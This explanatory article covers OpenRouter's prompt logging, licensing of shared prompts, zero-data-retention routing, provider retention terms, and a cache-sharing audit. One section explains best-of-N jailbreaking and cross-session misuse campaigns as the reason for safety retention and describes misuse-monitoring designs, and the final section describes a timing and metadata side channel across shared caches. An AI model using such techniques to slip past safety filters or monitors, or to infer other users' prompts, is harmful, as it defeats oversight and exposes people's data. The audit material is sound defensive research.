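# OpenRouter's policies on prompt logging, data retention and content moderation

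## What OpenRouter stores and how it samples prompts for its rankings

OpenRouter is a New York company that gives people and software access to hundreds of large language models through one account and one programming interface (API). Other companies, called providers, run the models and answer the requests. A provider may not be the developer of the model it runs. In November 2026 OpenRouter said it had millions of users. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives the fullest description of OpenRouter's traffic. It reported more than 300 active models from over 60 providers, with more than half of usage outside the United States.

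A request from OpenRouter's chat window or a customer's own application goes first to OpenRouter, which picks a provider that serves the chosen model and forwards the prompt. The provider runs the model and returns the response to the user through OpenRouter. OpenRouter may keep text in a log that the customer has switched on, in the pool of prompts that customers share for a discount, in a short-lived cache of responses, in temporary storage for large batch jobs, or in a store of uploaded files. A classifier also processes the opening of each prompt in a small random sample. The provider may keep the text or train on it under its own rules.

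### Metadata, private logs, shared prompts and topic labels

By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts or responses. Its privacy page, as of December 5, 2026, lists two exceptions that apply without an opt-in: content flagged as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and requests to model endpoints labelled "Safety Retention", where OpenRouter or the provider may keep text to prevent abuse.

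| | Default | What OpenRouter keeps | Who can read it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | On for every request | Model, provider, time, token counts, speed | The customer and OpenRouter; researchers, in anonymized form | Reporting, model rankings, the customer's activity log |
| Private logging | Off | Full prompts and responses | The customer | Debugging and comparing responses |
| Data-sharing discount | Off | Full prompts and responses | OpenRouter, and anyone to whom it licenses the anonymized text | Product improvement and OpenRouter's own business |
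| Anonymous categorization | On, for a small random sample | A topic label without the text | OpenRouter; the public, as totals | Rankings and usage reports |

Metadata describes a request without including its text. *State of AI* used records of the time, the model and provider, the number of tokens (the units, usually words or parts of words, that models process and customers are billed for), and details such as whether the user cancelled the response or used outside tools. Such a log shows when and how heavily a customer uses each model and how long the prompts are, but not what they are about. On an undated support page, in a copy from June 2026, OpenRouter says it will not delete these activity logs on request because of operational and compliance requirements, and that it has no plans to change this.

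According to a June 2026 copy of OpenRouter's *Input & Output Logging*, private logging is in beta and stores the text of prompts and responses, encrypted, in a separate Google Cloud storage project for at least three months. After that, OpenRouter may keep the text at its discretion until the account owner asks for deletion. Private logging covers only requests made after the customer turns it on, and excludes those sent through OpenRouter's European address. OpenRouter promises not to access or use the text.

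OpenRouter's pages differ on who inside a customer's organization can read these logs. According to the June documentation, only administrators could. According to the December 5 privacy page, administrators can view all entries and ordinary members can view their own. The product probably changed between the two. Under either version, employees should assume that their employer can read every logged prompt.

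OpenRouter gives customers a 1% discount on all model usage if they let it use their prompts and responses to improve its product. Customers can turn this data-sharing setting and private logging on or off independently.

### The licence on shared prompts

Customers who opt into "prompt logging" in return for the 1% give OpenRouter broader rights than "product improvement" suggests. Under section 6.2 of the August 31 version of OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), they grant it a "worldwide, perpetual, irrevocable" licence to store, adapt and distribute their prompts and responses, with the right to sublicense. The purposes include providing the service and "our own commercial and business purposes", and one listed example is permission to "license or sell your User Content in anonymized form".

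ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter Terms of Service* (2026), a machine-written record of changes to the terms, dates the clause's current wording to July 6 and rates the permissions as largely similar to the earlier ones. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), last updated on June 22, supports that reading because it already contained the same right to license or sell. However, enterprise customers can opt into prompt logging and chat logging separately, while under the general terms opting into prompt logging also turns on chat logging.

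The licence in the clause is "irrevocable", so a customer who later turns the setting off stops sharing new prompts but does not take back the licence on old ones. "Anonymized" means that OpenRouter no longer associates the text with the customer or the account. A prompt could meet that definition and still contain a patient's name or an unreleased product plan. OpenRouter may well strip out such details before any transfer, but the clause does not require it to.

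The label "prompt logging" is also misleading, because it sounds like the private debugging log. Section 6.3 covers private logs separately, under the name Private Prompt Storage, and grants a much narrower licence, which is revocable and only allows OpenRouter to display the content back to the customer. Section 6.2 does not mention the discount, but its broad licence almost certainly applies to the discount setting, since private logs are covered elsewhere.

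OpenRouter states on its privacy page of December 5, 2026 that it "has never sold or licensed prompt data", and in November it wrote on its data page, "We don't sell prompt data." Both statements are compatible with the licence in section 6.2, which permits OpenRouter to sell opted-in text but does not require it to. The statements rest on the company's word and do not bind it in future, so it could begin selling that text without amending the licence. Customers who want more protection can withhold permission by leaving the setting off.

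### Uploaded files, cached responses and batch jobs

Three other features store content even when private logging and the discount are both off.

The Files API lets a customer upload a document once and refer to it in later requests. Under section 6.9 of the terms, OpenRouter keeps the file until the customer deletes it or closes the account, and sends it to the provider with each request that uses it. According to its developer documentation, OpenRouter accepts PDFs, images, office documents, audio and plain text, up to 100 MB per file. OpenRouter added a passage on these files to its privacy policy on August 31, 2026. According to a comparison of the old and new wording by ConductAtlas (2026), OpenRouter promises to encrypt the files and not to train its own models on them. Its staff may open them only to investigate a suspected violation, respond to legal process, or provide support the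 customer has requested. These rules do not cover images and recordings sent inside an ordinary request, which the policy calls ephemeral.

OpenRouter's response caching, which Thomas (2026) announced in *Response Caching* on April 30, is off by default. When a customer turns it on, OpenRouter stores the response to a request and returns it if an identical request arrives, without contacting the provider or charging for tokens. According to the June 2026 copy of OpenRouter's *Response Caching*, a cached response lasts five minutes unless the customer chooses another period, up to 24 hours, and only the API key that created it can retrieve it. OpenRouter recognizes a repeated request by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the request, so it does not need to keep the prompt for matching. It disables the cache for accounts that enforce zero data retention, a policy of not routinely storing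 text after processing.

Some batch jobs are too large to process in memory, so Section 6.3(b) of the terms allows OpenRouter to store the content of batch jobs temporarily. OpenRouter may access this content only to operate, secure or troubleshoot the service, or where the law requires. ConductAtlas first detected this clause on July 28, 2026. The storage period varies by feature, and OpenRouter can change it by editing the documentation.

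The customer starts each of these, so they fit the spirit of OpenRouter's rule that it stores text only on request. But they are missing from the short list of exceptions on the privacy page. A customer who relied on that list might not realize that a contract uploaded in September is still stored in December.

### From prompt to topic label

OpenRouter's public statistics come from two kinds of data. Totals by model, such as the number of tokens each one handled in a week, need only metadata. Shares by topic, such as how much of the traffic is programming, need something to read the prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues describe how this worked in 2025:

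1. OpenRouter draws a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses, or 2,500 in every million.
2. A module named GoogleTagClassifier takes up to the first 1,000 characters of the prompt and uses classifyText, a text-classification service of Google Cloud.
3. The service returns one or more topics from a fixed tree, for example "Programming" under "Computers & Electronics", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
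4. Topics that score below 0.5 drop out.
5. The researchers group the remaining topics into broad categories, among them programming, roleplay, translation, education and creative writing. A residual category, "others", is absent from most of their analyses.

The researchers never saw a prompt or a response. They worked with metadata for billions of requests and with the finished labels, which were consistently available only from May 2025. The topic figures therefore cover about half a year, compared with thirteen months for most of the model figures.

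The thousand characters that the classifier reads are fewer than 200 words of English, and many applications open every prompt with standing instructions. If the classifier reads from the top of such a prompt, its label may describe the instructions and miss the user's question. Prompts that span several subjects can receive more than one label. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed tree of topics handles new kinds of use poorly. The PDF of the study includes Google's "Adult" topic in roleplay, but the web edition makes it a separate category, so a roleplay percentage quoted from the study is ambiguous unless the edition is given.

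OpenRouter may have changed classifiers since then. On its December 2026 privacy page, it mentions only a model with a zero-data-retention policy and doesn't name Google.

### Whose prompts are in the sample

The study and OpenRouter's own documents conflict on whether sampling requires consent. In the PDF edition, Aubakirova and colleagues write that sampling is "not performed automatically for every user, nor is it done without consent". They say that users who agree to share data get the discount, and that those who prefer privacy can keep their data out of analytics altogether.

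Under section 6.5 of the August 2026 terms, by contrast, customers grant OpenRouter a licence to categorize their inputs simply by using the service. The enterprise agreement contains the same clause. On its December 5 privacy page, OpenRouter says that for customers who have not opted in to sharing, it stores any category "completely anonymously" and never links it to an account. This implies that OpenRouter samples their prompts too, since it would otherwise have no categories to store.

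The study's paragraph on consent most likely conflates the discount, which requires an opt-in, with the categorization, which does not. A policy change after the study appeared in December 2025 is a less likely explanation for the difference. OpenRouter's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated April 15 of that year and still on the company's site in 2026, already provided for assigning each input a topic category for use on the rankings page. It did not require consent for this, though it did for disclosing prompts to corporate partners. The web edition of the study also describes the classifier without the paragraph on consent. In any case, the terms are the safer guide for current customers because they are the contract.

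The opt-in version protects privacy better because the classifier never receives text from a customer who left the setting off, whereas under the terms it may receive text from anyone. At the 2025 rate, each prompt has a one in 400 chance of being sampled. If OpenRouter samples each prompt independently, a customer who sends *n* prompts has a probability of 1 − 0.9975ⁿ of having at least one classified, which is about 50% after 277 prompts and 92% after 1,000. A busy application will have prompts classified every day. OpenRouter then keeps only a topic label with no account attached, so the lasting exposure is slight if the system works as described. The remaining risk is that a second system, which the customer did not choose, processes the prompt.

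The ranking is reversed for statistics, where a random sample of all traffic is more reliable than a sample of volunteers. With a million randomly sampled and labelled prompts, the standard error on a 20% share is 0.04 percentage points. A volunteer sample of any size can be far off, because people who accept a discount for their data may use models differently from people who decline.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that roleplay makes up 20% of requests, that customers opt in for 10% of roleplay requests, and that they opt in for 5% of everything else. Of 1,000 requests, 200 are roleplay and 20 of those enter the sample; 800 are something else and 40 of those enter. Roleplay then accounts for 20 of 60 sampled requests, or 33%. In general, if a topic's true share is *p*, its opt-in rate *a* and the rate for all other requests *b*, its share of the sample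 is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*),

which equals *p* only when the two rates are the same. Reverse the rates in the example and roleplay falls to 11%. It is hard to guess which direction would apply in practice. Hobbyists might welcome a discount that a company with confidential code would refuse, yet people may also be shy about sharing intimate fiction. Correcting the figures would take the opt-in rate for each topic, and OpenRouter could hardly measure that without categorizing the prompts of customers who had not opted in.

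None of this affects the statistics drawn from metadata, which OpenRouter records regardless of the customer's settings. Most of the outside users it listed in November 2026 appear to rely on these statistics. By OpenRouter's account, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, used request counts to measure the spread of AI models, citing 97.5 million requests within four weeks. Economists at MIT and Boston University built a daily dataset of models to study demand and how users substitute one model for another. Reuters has used the market shares, and Cisco cited the rankings in a white paper on infrastructure. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, used *State of AI* itself for a policy report on AI sovereignty.

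## What providers may keep and train on

A provider that deletes every prompt after answering it has nothing to train on. One that keeps prompts for a month may still promise never to train on them, but the stored text can leak, and a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, as part of a copyright suit brought by The New York Times. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it never had their text.

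### How OpenRouter records each policy

OpenRouter records a data policy for each endpoint, meaning one model as served by one provider, because a provider's general policy may not apply to everything it runs. It also sometimes negotiates agreements that protect privacy better than the provider's default terms. If it cannot establish a clear policy, it assumes the endpoint retains prompts and trains on them, and marks it that way. Some endpoints marked this way may therefore belong to providers that do neither.

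Whether an endpoint counts as zero data retention (ZDR) can depend on the provider as well as the model. According to the June 2026 copy of OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*, Anthropic's own endpoints did not count as ZDR, but Anthropic models on the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex did. OpenAI's own endpoints did not qualify either, but OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure did.

OpenRouter does not guarantee these records. In section 6.1 of its August 31 terms, it says it has opted out of training "where possible" and strives to show each model's status accurately. Section 16 disclaims any warranty about how providers handle, retain or train on data. Section 17 generally caps OpenRouter's liability at the greater of $100 and the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, so a customer harmed by a provider's broken promise would probably recover little from OpenRouter.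 Providers can also change their terms, and a customer who keeps using the model accepts the new ones. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement*, which covers personal data, makes the customer responsible for reviewing each model's terms and configuring the account to match.

### The three tiers

OpenRouter sorts endpoints into three tiers:

- Zero retention: the provider does not routinely store prompts or responses after processing.
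- Safety Retention: the provider may keep prompts and responses from any request, but only to prevent abuse and not for training.
- Retention for a stated period: the provider keeps data for the time shown in OpenRouter's table, and may train on it if the table says so.

The definition of "Safety Retention" limits why a provider may store text, but not how much. OpenRouter notes that a request can be stored without being flagged, so despite the name, providers may keep more than suspicious text. OpenRouter's documentation on provider policies mentions storage only by the provider, but under its privacy page, OpenRouter may keep the text too, so customers should plan for both.

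Google's version of Safety Retention, which it has required for its own models on Vertex since October 18, 2026, is narrower. By default, Google does not keep prompts, but it may keep for up to 90 days any that its safety classifiers flag. According to Google Cloud's documentation, authorized employees may read the flagged prompts, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. OpenRouter's shared account apparently lacks that exemption. Customers whose own Google agreement includes ZDR can still get it by using their own key.

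OpenAI's ZDR is a third arrangement under the same name, in which the company can withdraw a model's eligibility from a particular customer, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Customers therefore cannot tell from the ZDR label alone how much text a provider will store.

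### Providers' own terms

The table compares the standard terms of four companies as of late 2026. OpenRouter's special agreements may improve on them for particular endpoints.

| Service | Training | Default retention | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Only if the customer opts in | Prompts and responses, usually up to 30 days | ZDR, with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's API, for Claude Fable and Mythos | Only with explicit permission | Prompts and responses, at least 30 days | Temporary ZDR on Fable, or customer-held storage, for eligible customers |
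| Google Cloud, for most Google models | Not on the logged prompts | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, for Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | Not on the logged text | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Approved projects, if the developer offers ZDR |
| Amazon Bedrock, for Claude Fable and Mythos | Anthropic may not train | Prompts and responses, at least 30 days | Customer-held storage, for eligible customers |

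None of these companies trains on business customers' text by default. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* bars Anthropic from training on it. The main differences are in retention. OpenAI can extend its 30-day retention period if the law requires it or if OpenAI considers an extension reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Google keeps more text from its competitors' strongest models than from most of its own. The exception is Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), for which Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days whether or not a classifier flags them.

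Open-weight models need a closer check because anyone can download and run them. The developer may serve a model itself, perhaps from China, while American hosts serve it under different terms. Knowing a host's reputation does not replace checking the endpoint's record. OpenRouter described Venice as a "privacy-focused" provider when it added the company in July 2025, but that phrase does not specify a retention period or rule out training.

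### Free and stealth models

Customers can choose, separately for paid and free models, whether OpenRouter may send their prompts to providers that train on them. Forbidding this can make some models unavailable. It should also exclude endpoints with unknown policies, since OpenRouter marks those as training. The settings do not affect OpenRouter's own use of prompts, which depends on the data-sharing discount.

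Some companies test models by releasing them for free under code names, without identifying themselves. These "stealth" models have included Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha in April 2025 and Cypher Alpha that July. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), updated on September 14, lets such providers collect prompts and responses to train and improve the model. The model's listing must indicate whether the provider intends to do so.

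Stealth models are a poor choice for confidential work because the companies behind them are anonymous. OpenRouter tells customers in its general terms to review the terms of each model, but customers cannot look up an unnamed company's reputation, location or privacy record. A programmer who pastes in a private codebase may be giving it to a competitor.

### Retention rules for the strongest models

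In 2026 Anthropic made retention a condition of using its most capable models. The rule took effect on June 9 with Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. According to a July copy of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and responses are stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, so switching from Anthropic's own endpoints to Bedrock or Vertex no longer avoids retention. Consumers and businesses without zero data retention (ZDR) saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their text. Customers with ZDR had to turn retention on or stay with older models.

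Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is about 95%. A filter that checks each request separately and then discards it cannot link the 300 together. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many sessions. In September, Anthropic described an operation that targeted about 50 organizations. One AI agent handed out parts of the work to others, and stolen credentials carried over from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

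Many customers accepted this reasoning but could not accept the storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on September 1, summarizes feedback from more than 100 of them. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers and amend contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, which makes outside review difficult. Anthropic had limited that review to a small group of approved staff, who could normally read only flagged conversations, and it logged their access. These limits were not enough for some customers. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined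 to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions.

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

OpenAI took a different approach. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, it previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse across requests without giving up ZDR:

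1. The customer keeps its prompts and responses on infrastructure that it controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems scan related interactions for patterns of misuse.
3. If they detect a risk, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the activity but not the text.
4. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

OpenAI also planned a version in which it would itself store the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls. By late 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation listed Private Safety Processing with customer-controlled storage as an option. It separately listed Private Retention, in which OpenAI keeps encrypted text on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

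Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. Customers can store the monitored text in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems scan the text and send any warnings to the customer's security team, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff.

Both designs weaken the case for Anthropic's original rule. The safety argument is a reason for someone to keep a history of requests, but not necessarily the developer. However, if the customer keeps the history and the developer's staff cannot read the text behind a warning, they depend on the customer to investigate. This works well when a thief has stolen the customer's credentials, but badly when the customer is the attacker, which may be one reason to limit such arrangements to approved organizations.

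Neither system makes the text unreadable to software. As *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out, the developer's scanner has to decrypt and read the text wherever it is stored. Customers still have to trust that the scanner reports only what the developer says it reports.

### Where the rules stand for the newest models

EFS is available only as a public beta. Kovacs (2026) reported the launch on November 24 in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. According to Pogorelec, eligible organizations can use it through Anthropic's own platform, including the version on AWS, and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft's equivalent service, Foundry, is still to come.

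The 30-day minimum remains the default for Anthropic's newest models. A November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, with both 5.2 models designated on November 9. Until they move to EFS, eligible customers can use the three Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications. The offer excludes the Mythos models, so Willing's headline that Anthropic is dropping the requirement for "Mythos and Fable 5.1" is overstated.

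Anthropic and Google differ on how data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is handled on Google Cloud. In July Anthropic said the retained data stays in Google's cloud, but Google Cloud says customers must enable sharing of this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both could be true if Anthropic's systems read the text where Google stores it. It is safer for customers to assume that Anthropic has some form of access.

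Logging rules for OpenAI's newest models depend on the platform. On its own API, OpenAI keeps its usual 30-day logs unless it has approved the customer for ZDR or a related control. On Google Cloud, all prompts and responses for every version of GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna are logged for up to 30 days.

These exemptions do not automatically cover people who use the models through OpenRouter. On a shared account, OpenRouter is the provider's customer, so a company's own ZDR or EFS arrangement does not cover requests it sends through that account. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to extend the temporary ZDR option to their eligible business customers, but only under terms agreed with Anthropic. Without such terms, a Fable endpoint would most likely be in the third tier, because OpenRouter appears to use the Safety Retention label only for Google's models and for models from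 developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI. A company with its own provider agreement can avoid the problem by sending requests through its own key.

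## What zero data retention covers and leaves out

Customers can require zero data retention (ZDR) for requests they send through OpenRouter. This requirement is a routing rule and does not change what any provider does with a prompt. OpenRouter excludes endpoints that don't meet the requirement before it chooses one, and the request fails if none are left.

OpenRouter loosened its definition of zero data retention (ZDR) during 2026. In June, it described ZDR as a provider not storing data "for any period of time". By November 20, it defined ZDR as "no routine storage" of prompts or responses after processing, with an exception for content flagged as possible CSAM. The newer wording fits the providers' actual practices better but leaves open what counts as routine.

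### How OpenRouter applies the rule

A customer can turn ZDR on in the account's privacy settings, in a guardrail (a set of limits that a customer places on its own API keys or members), or in a single request, by adding `zdr: true`. OpenRouter combines the three with a logical "or":

ZDR applies = account setting OR guardrail OR request.

A request can therefore add ZDR but never switch it off. If the account requires ZDR, a programmer who writes `zdr: false` changes nothing.

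The account and guardrail settings apply separately to each group of models. In June the groups were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and everything else, and OpenRouter has since added a fifth. For example, a company could require ZDR from the many hosts of open-weight models and still use Anthropic's own endpoints.

When ZDR applies, the customer also chooses whether to allow Safety Retention endpoints, which may store text, but only to prevent abuse. A guardrail can exclude these endpoints if the account allows them, but it cannot override an account-level exclusion. By default, self-serve accounts allow them and enterprise accounts exclude them.

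Suppose that four endpoints serve the same model under different data policies:

| Endpoint's policy | ZDR off | ZDR on, self-serve default | ZDR on, enterprise default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Available | Available | Available |
| Safety Retention | Available | Available | Removed |
| 30-day retention, no training | Available | Removed | Removed |
| Unknown | Available only if the customer permits training | Removed | Removed |

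A self-serve customer who sends `zdr: true` without having changed the privacy settings can reach two endpoints, a zero-retention endpoint and a Safety Retention endpoint that may store the text. The request goes to the Safety Retention endpoint if the zero-retention one is down, and may go there even when both are working, because OpenRouter does not promise to try the zero-retention endpoint first. An enterprise customer who sends the same request can reach only the zero-retention endpoint, so the request fails if that endpoint is down.

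To close this gap, the customer selects "ZDR only" in the privacy settings, once for Google models and once for all other models. The equivalent fields on a guardrail are:

```
"allow_safety_retention_google": false,
"allow_safety_retention_other": false
```

Individual requests have no equivalent switch, because `zdr: true` follows whatever the account and guardrail settings allow. A developer who controls the code but not the account settings cannot tell from the code alone how strict the rule is.

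The self-serve default keeps more models available but makes the name "ZDR" misleading. In June, a customer who required ZDR for Google's models could still reach them on Vertex. After Google switched to Safety Retention there in October, self-serve customers could keep sending the same requests to the same endpoints, but with weaker protection. Enterprise customers on the default setting lost those endpoints unless they had their own agreement with Google.

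OpenRouter also publishes a machine-readable list of endpoints eligible under ZDR. The list includes the Safety Retention endpoints, so software that treats every entry as zero retention will be wrong about some of them. As of December 2, OpenRouter still said on its provider policies page that it has no routing rules based on providers' retention policies. This statement probably predates ZDR routing.

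### Tools, customers' own keys and private endpoints

Zero data retention (ZDR) covers only the endpoint that runs the model. If the model searches the web, a search company receives the query, which can reveal much of what the prompt was about, and handles it under its own policy. The one exception is that OpenRouter blocks its web search and page-fetching tools from using a service called Firecrawl when the account or a guardrail requires ZDR. OpenRouter does not mention the same protection for customers who ask for ZDR only in the request.

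Tools can keep text longer than models do. According to an October 30, 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google keeps queries derived from prompts for up to three days when a model uses Google Search, and keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days when a model uses Google Maps. Customers cannot turn off this storage while using either feature.

ZDR also does not stop OpenRouter from storing data at the customer's request. A company that requires ZDR and turns on private logging will still have its prompts in the log.

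Customers can also "bring their own key" (BYOK) and have OpenRouter send requests through their own account with a provider. According to a November 28 copy of OpenRouter's *Bring your own API Keys*, the ordinary ZDR rules apply to these requests by default. If OpenRouter's records show that an endpoint retains prompts, ZDR blocks it even if the customer's contract with the provider forbids retention. An administrator can unblock it by declaring on the key that the account has ZDR.

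OpenRouter cannot see the contract and does not check the declaration, so if the declaration is mistaken, confidential text can go to an endpoint that stores it, even with the ZDR setting on. The declaration also overrides "ZDR only" for Safety Retention, so OpenRouter advises customers to make it only if their agreement rules out Safety Retention too. The rules on training still follow OpenRouter's own record of the endpoint, whatever the customer declares. The declaration has no effect on video models, because providers store each finished video until the customer downloads it.

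Private endpoints connect OpenRouter to a deployment in the customer's own provider account. OpenRouter treats a new private endpoint as retaining data until the customer declares otherwise, and it does not verify the declaration. If OpenRouter's staff have assigned the endpoint a policy, that policy applies instead.

Vercel, a cloud company with a similar gateway to AI models, also excludes provider-run tools from its ZDR guarantee. It is stricter than OpenRouter about customers' keys, and under ZDR it skips any key that the customer has not marked as compliant.

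### Is a cached prompt a retained prompt?

Prompt caching is a harder case because the provider keeps data after answering, though usually not the text itself. To process a prompt, a language model computes arrays of numbers called keys and values for each token, then uses them to generate the response. If another request begins with the same text, the provider can reuse those arrays and compute only the part that differs. Caching is "implicit" when the provider does this automatically and "explicit" when the customer marks what to save.

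On most of its models since GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the opening of a prompt and 0.1 times to reuse it. For ten requests with the same long opening, that part costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, compared with 10 times without caching.

OpenRouter allows endpoints with implicit caching under ZDR. Clark (2025), in *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, set out its reasons on October 23 of that year. Providers may hold the arrays in three places:

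- Memory on the graphics processor, where the model is running.
- The host computer's main memory, which takes the overflow.
- Solid-state drives (SSDs) beside the processors, which let a provider keep more sessions ready than its memory can hold.

Clark argues that nobody counts the use of working memory as retention, so the dispute is about what providers store on drives. The drives should hold only the numerical arrays and a one-way hash of the prompt, which the provider uses to recognize a repeated opening. OpenRouter checked with the large cloud companies that host proprietary models and found that they were not writing text or tokens to the drives. It also checked with Groq and Cerebras, which run models on their own chips, and both cached only in main memory. Clark adds that the cached data is short-lived, usually encrypted on the drives, and separate from the provider's logs. He concludes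 that endpoints with implicit caching and no other persistent storage qualify as ZDR.

The claim that the arrays are not recoverable "as user data" is the weakest part of this argument. Clark concedes that providers should protect the arrays and that recent research has challenged the belief that nobody can turn them back into text. The arrays must carry enough of the prompt for the model to continue from them, so they very likely reveal something about it. Clark argues more convincingly that storing them briefly on a local drive is little riskier than holding the same values in memory.

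Google disagreed at the time, telling customers in an October 28, 2025 copy of its data-governance page that they must disable caching to achieve zero data retention. But by May 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* stated that in-memory caching for up to 24 hours "does not violate zero data retention".

By October 30, 2026, Google Cloud had added a "durable" cache. On supported Gemini models, Google by default stores keys and values in encrypted storage for up to 24 hours when memory is full. Google no longer states that in-memory caching is compatible with ZDR, and it again lists implicit caching among the things customers must address to achieve ZDR. Customers can disable the durable cache alone or all caching. Google's in-memory cache may also hold the inputs and outputs themselves, so the argument that caches contain no text does not apply to it.

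OpenAI classifies the cached arrays as "application state" but still treats the endpoints as eligible for ZDR. It may keep the arrays, encrypted, on storage attached to the processors for up to 24 hours. On older models that offer a choice, organizations with ZDR get memory-only caching by default. On GPT-5.5, OpenAI rejects requests for memory-only caching. On GPT-5.6 and later models, customers can set a minimum cache lifetime but not a shorter maximum, though they can avoid saving a prompt by choosing explicit caching and marking nothing to save.

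The companies largely agree about what happens to the data and mostly dispute whether it counts as "retention." For a customer worried about a leaked log or a court order, a day-old array of numbers is a much smaller problem than a month of readable prompts. A customer whose contract forbids storing anything derived from a client's documents needs more than OpenRouter's ZDR label. This limit is harder to notice because OpenRouter defends only "in-memory" caching in its documentation, while Clark's argument also covers caching on drives.

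### The CacheProbe audit

Even a cache that holds no text can reveal something about a prompt. A provider answers faster when it can reuse the cached opening of a prompt, and some providers report how many tokens came from the cache. If two customers share a cache, one can learn whether someone else has recently sent a particular opening. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) found that seven of 17 audited providers, including OpenAI, shared caches across all users. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have since limited sharing to a single account or organization.

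A provider that separates caches by organization may still put everyone who uses one of OpenRouter's shared accounts in the same cache.

Fahey, a researcher at Northeastern University, tested this between November 12 and December 8, 2025. The audit covered one model at each of three providers: GPT-4o mini at OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b at Groq, and Qwen3 8B at Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models. Fahey sent requests directly to each provider, through OpenRouter's shared accounts, and through OpenRouter with BYOK. Fahey tested each route with one account and with two, for a total of six configurations per provider.

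For each configuration, Fahey collected 250 pairs of measurements. In each pair, one request had a new random prompt, and the other began with the same text as a prompt sent just before it. The prompts were long strings of random letters, so a match with another user's prompt was practically impossible.

Fahey counted caching as detected if either of two tests was positive. The timing test was positive if response times differed with a p-value below 10⁻⁸, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than once in 100 million trials. The metadata test was positive if, for more than half of the repeated openings, the metadata showed that the provider had taken nearly all of the shared text from its cache.

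The results with two different accounts were:

| Provider | Direct | OpenRouter's shared accounts | BYOK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cache hits in 100% of requests, by metadata | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Sharing detected by timing, p = 4.08 × 10⁻¹⁵ | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cache hits in 4.8% of requests, by metadata | No sharing detected |

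The Groq and Fireworks results are convincing. At Groq, the provider's reports showed that one account's prompts sped up the processing of another's, although Fahey's wording leaves it unclear whether every request returned such a report. At Fireworks, the average wait fell from 0.428 to 0.386 seconds. The same test detected caching at Fireworks whenever both requests came from one account, and found none between accounts on the direct and BYOK routes, which suggests that the shared account is the cause.

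The OpenAI result is weaker. Fahey writes that all three providers showed sharing, but only 4.8% of the OpenAI requests, about 12 of 250, were hits, far below the paper's own 50% threshold. Still, chance is very unlikely to have produced even one hit. OpenRouter may have spread its traffic over several OpenAI accounts, or sent OpenAI a different routing key for each customer. Either would reduce sharing without eliminating it, and the audit cannot distinguish between them.

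Timing tests also provide little evidence about isolation at OpenAI, because they failed to detect caching there even within a single account. The evidence that OpenAI isolates direct customers from each other therefore comes from the metadata. The paper also has a minor error. Its text gives p-values of 0.13 to 0.69 for direct tests between accounts, but its results list 0.0083 for Groq. That value is still far above the threshold, so the error doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

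Three models are a small sample of the hundreds on OpenRouter, and providers may treat their other models differently. Google, for example, separates caches by project. If OpenRouter sends many customers' requests through one Google project, those customers could share a cache there too, but Fahey did not test Google.

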